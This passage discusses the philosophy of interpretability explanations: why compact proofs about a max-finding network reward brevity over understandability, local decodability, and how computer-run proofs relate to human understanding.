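The two scores don't directly reward unification or fruitfulness. The theorem about pure sequences applies to every network with the right architecture, but a proof that uses it for one network would score the same if the theorem held only for that network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a similar gap throughout interpretability, where researchers rarely try to explain many behaviours with the same components or find general laws about networks. One exception is the induction head, an attention head that helps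 a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Models seem to reuse it for many tasks.

A short proof is desirable because it might help someone understand the network, and whether it does depends on what a person can do with it. In most sciences, people may prefer a simple theory because they think it is more likely to be true. The bound from a compact proof doesn't need simplicity as evidence, because it is true however complicated the proof is.

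### Short and easy to follow

An explanation can be short and still take a lot of work to use. A typical pseudo-random number generator has a one-line rule that calculates each number from the one before. With many such rules, anyone who wants the millionth number has to calculate the first 999,999. A printed table of the numbers would be much longer, but a reader could look up the millionth immediately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest local decodability as a further virtue, meaning that one can use part of an explanation without unpacking all of it. They think a compressed explanation without this property does little to help people understand, and note that making an explanation more concise tends to make its parts harder to retrieve.

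People also need different things spelled out than a proof checker does. A logician who remembers a proof can store "and it goes on like that" in place of many steps, because she knows how to fill them in. The computation in a compact proof must carry out all of those steps. A worked example makes a textbook proof longer without making it more certain, but it may allow a student to follow the proof. How much someone needs to be told depends on what they already know, which is why Gauderis and colleagues treat the complexity of an explanation as partly subjective.

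A person doesn't gain understanding just by having a computer do the work. Wilkenfeld thinks scientists who rely on computers can understand their subject well if they know what sort of result to expect and how to set up the calculation. Someone who only knew which button to press would understand very little. Likewise, a person could run computation C, get a guarantee of 95%, and know nothing about how the network finds the largest number.

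A person would learn that mainly by reading the general argument Q and a description of the patterns in the weights. But proof length measures only the number of operations in C, which nobody reads one by one, so reducing it can make the proof harder to follow. The best type of sub-cubic proof takes about a sixteenth of the computation of the cubic proof and uses more of what the researchers discovered about the network. But to see why it works, a reader has to understand the gaps between tokens, the separate worst cases and the mean+diff trick, whereas the main idea of the cubic proof is that mixing two sequences can't be worse than the worse of the two.
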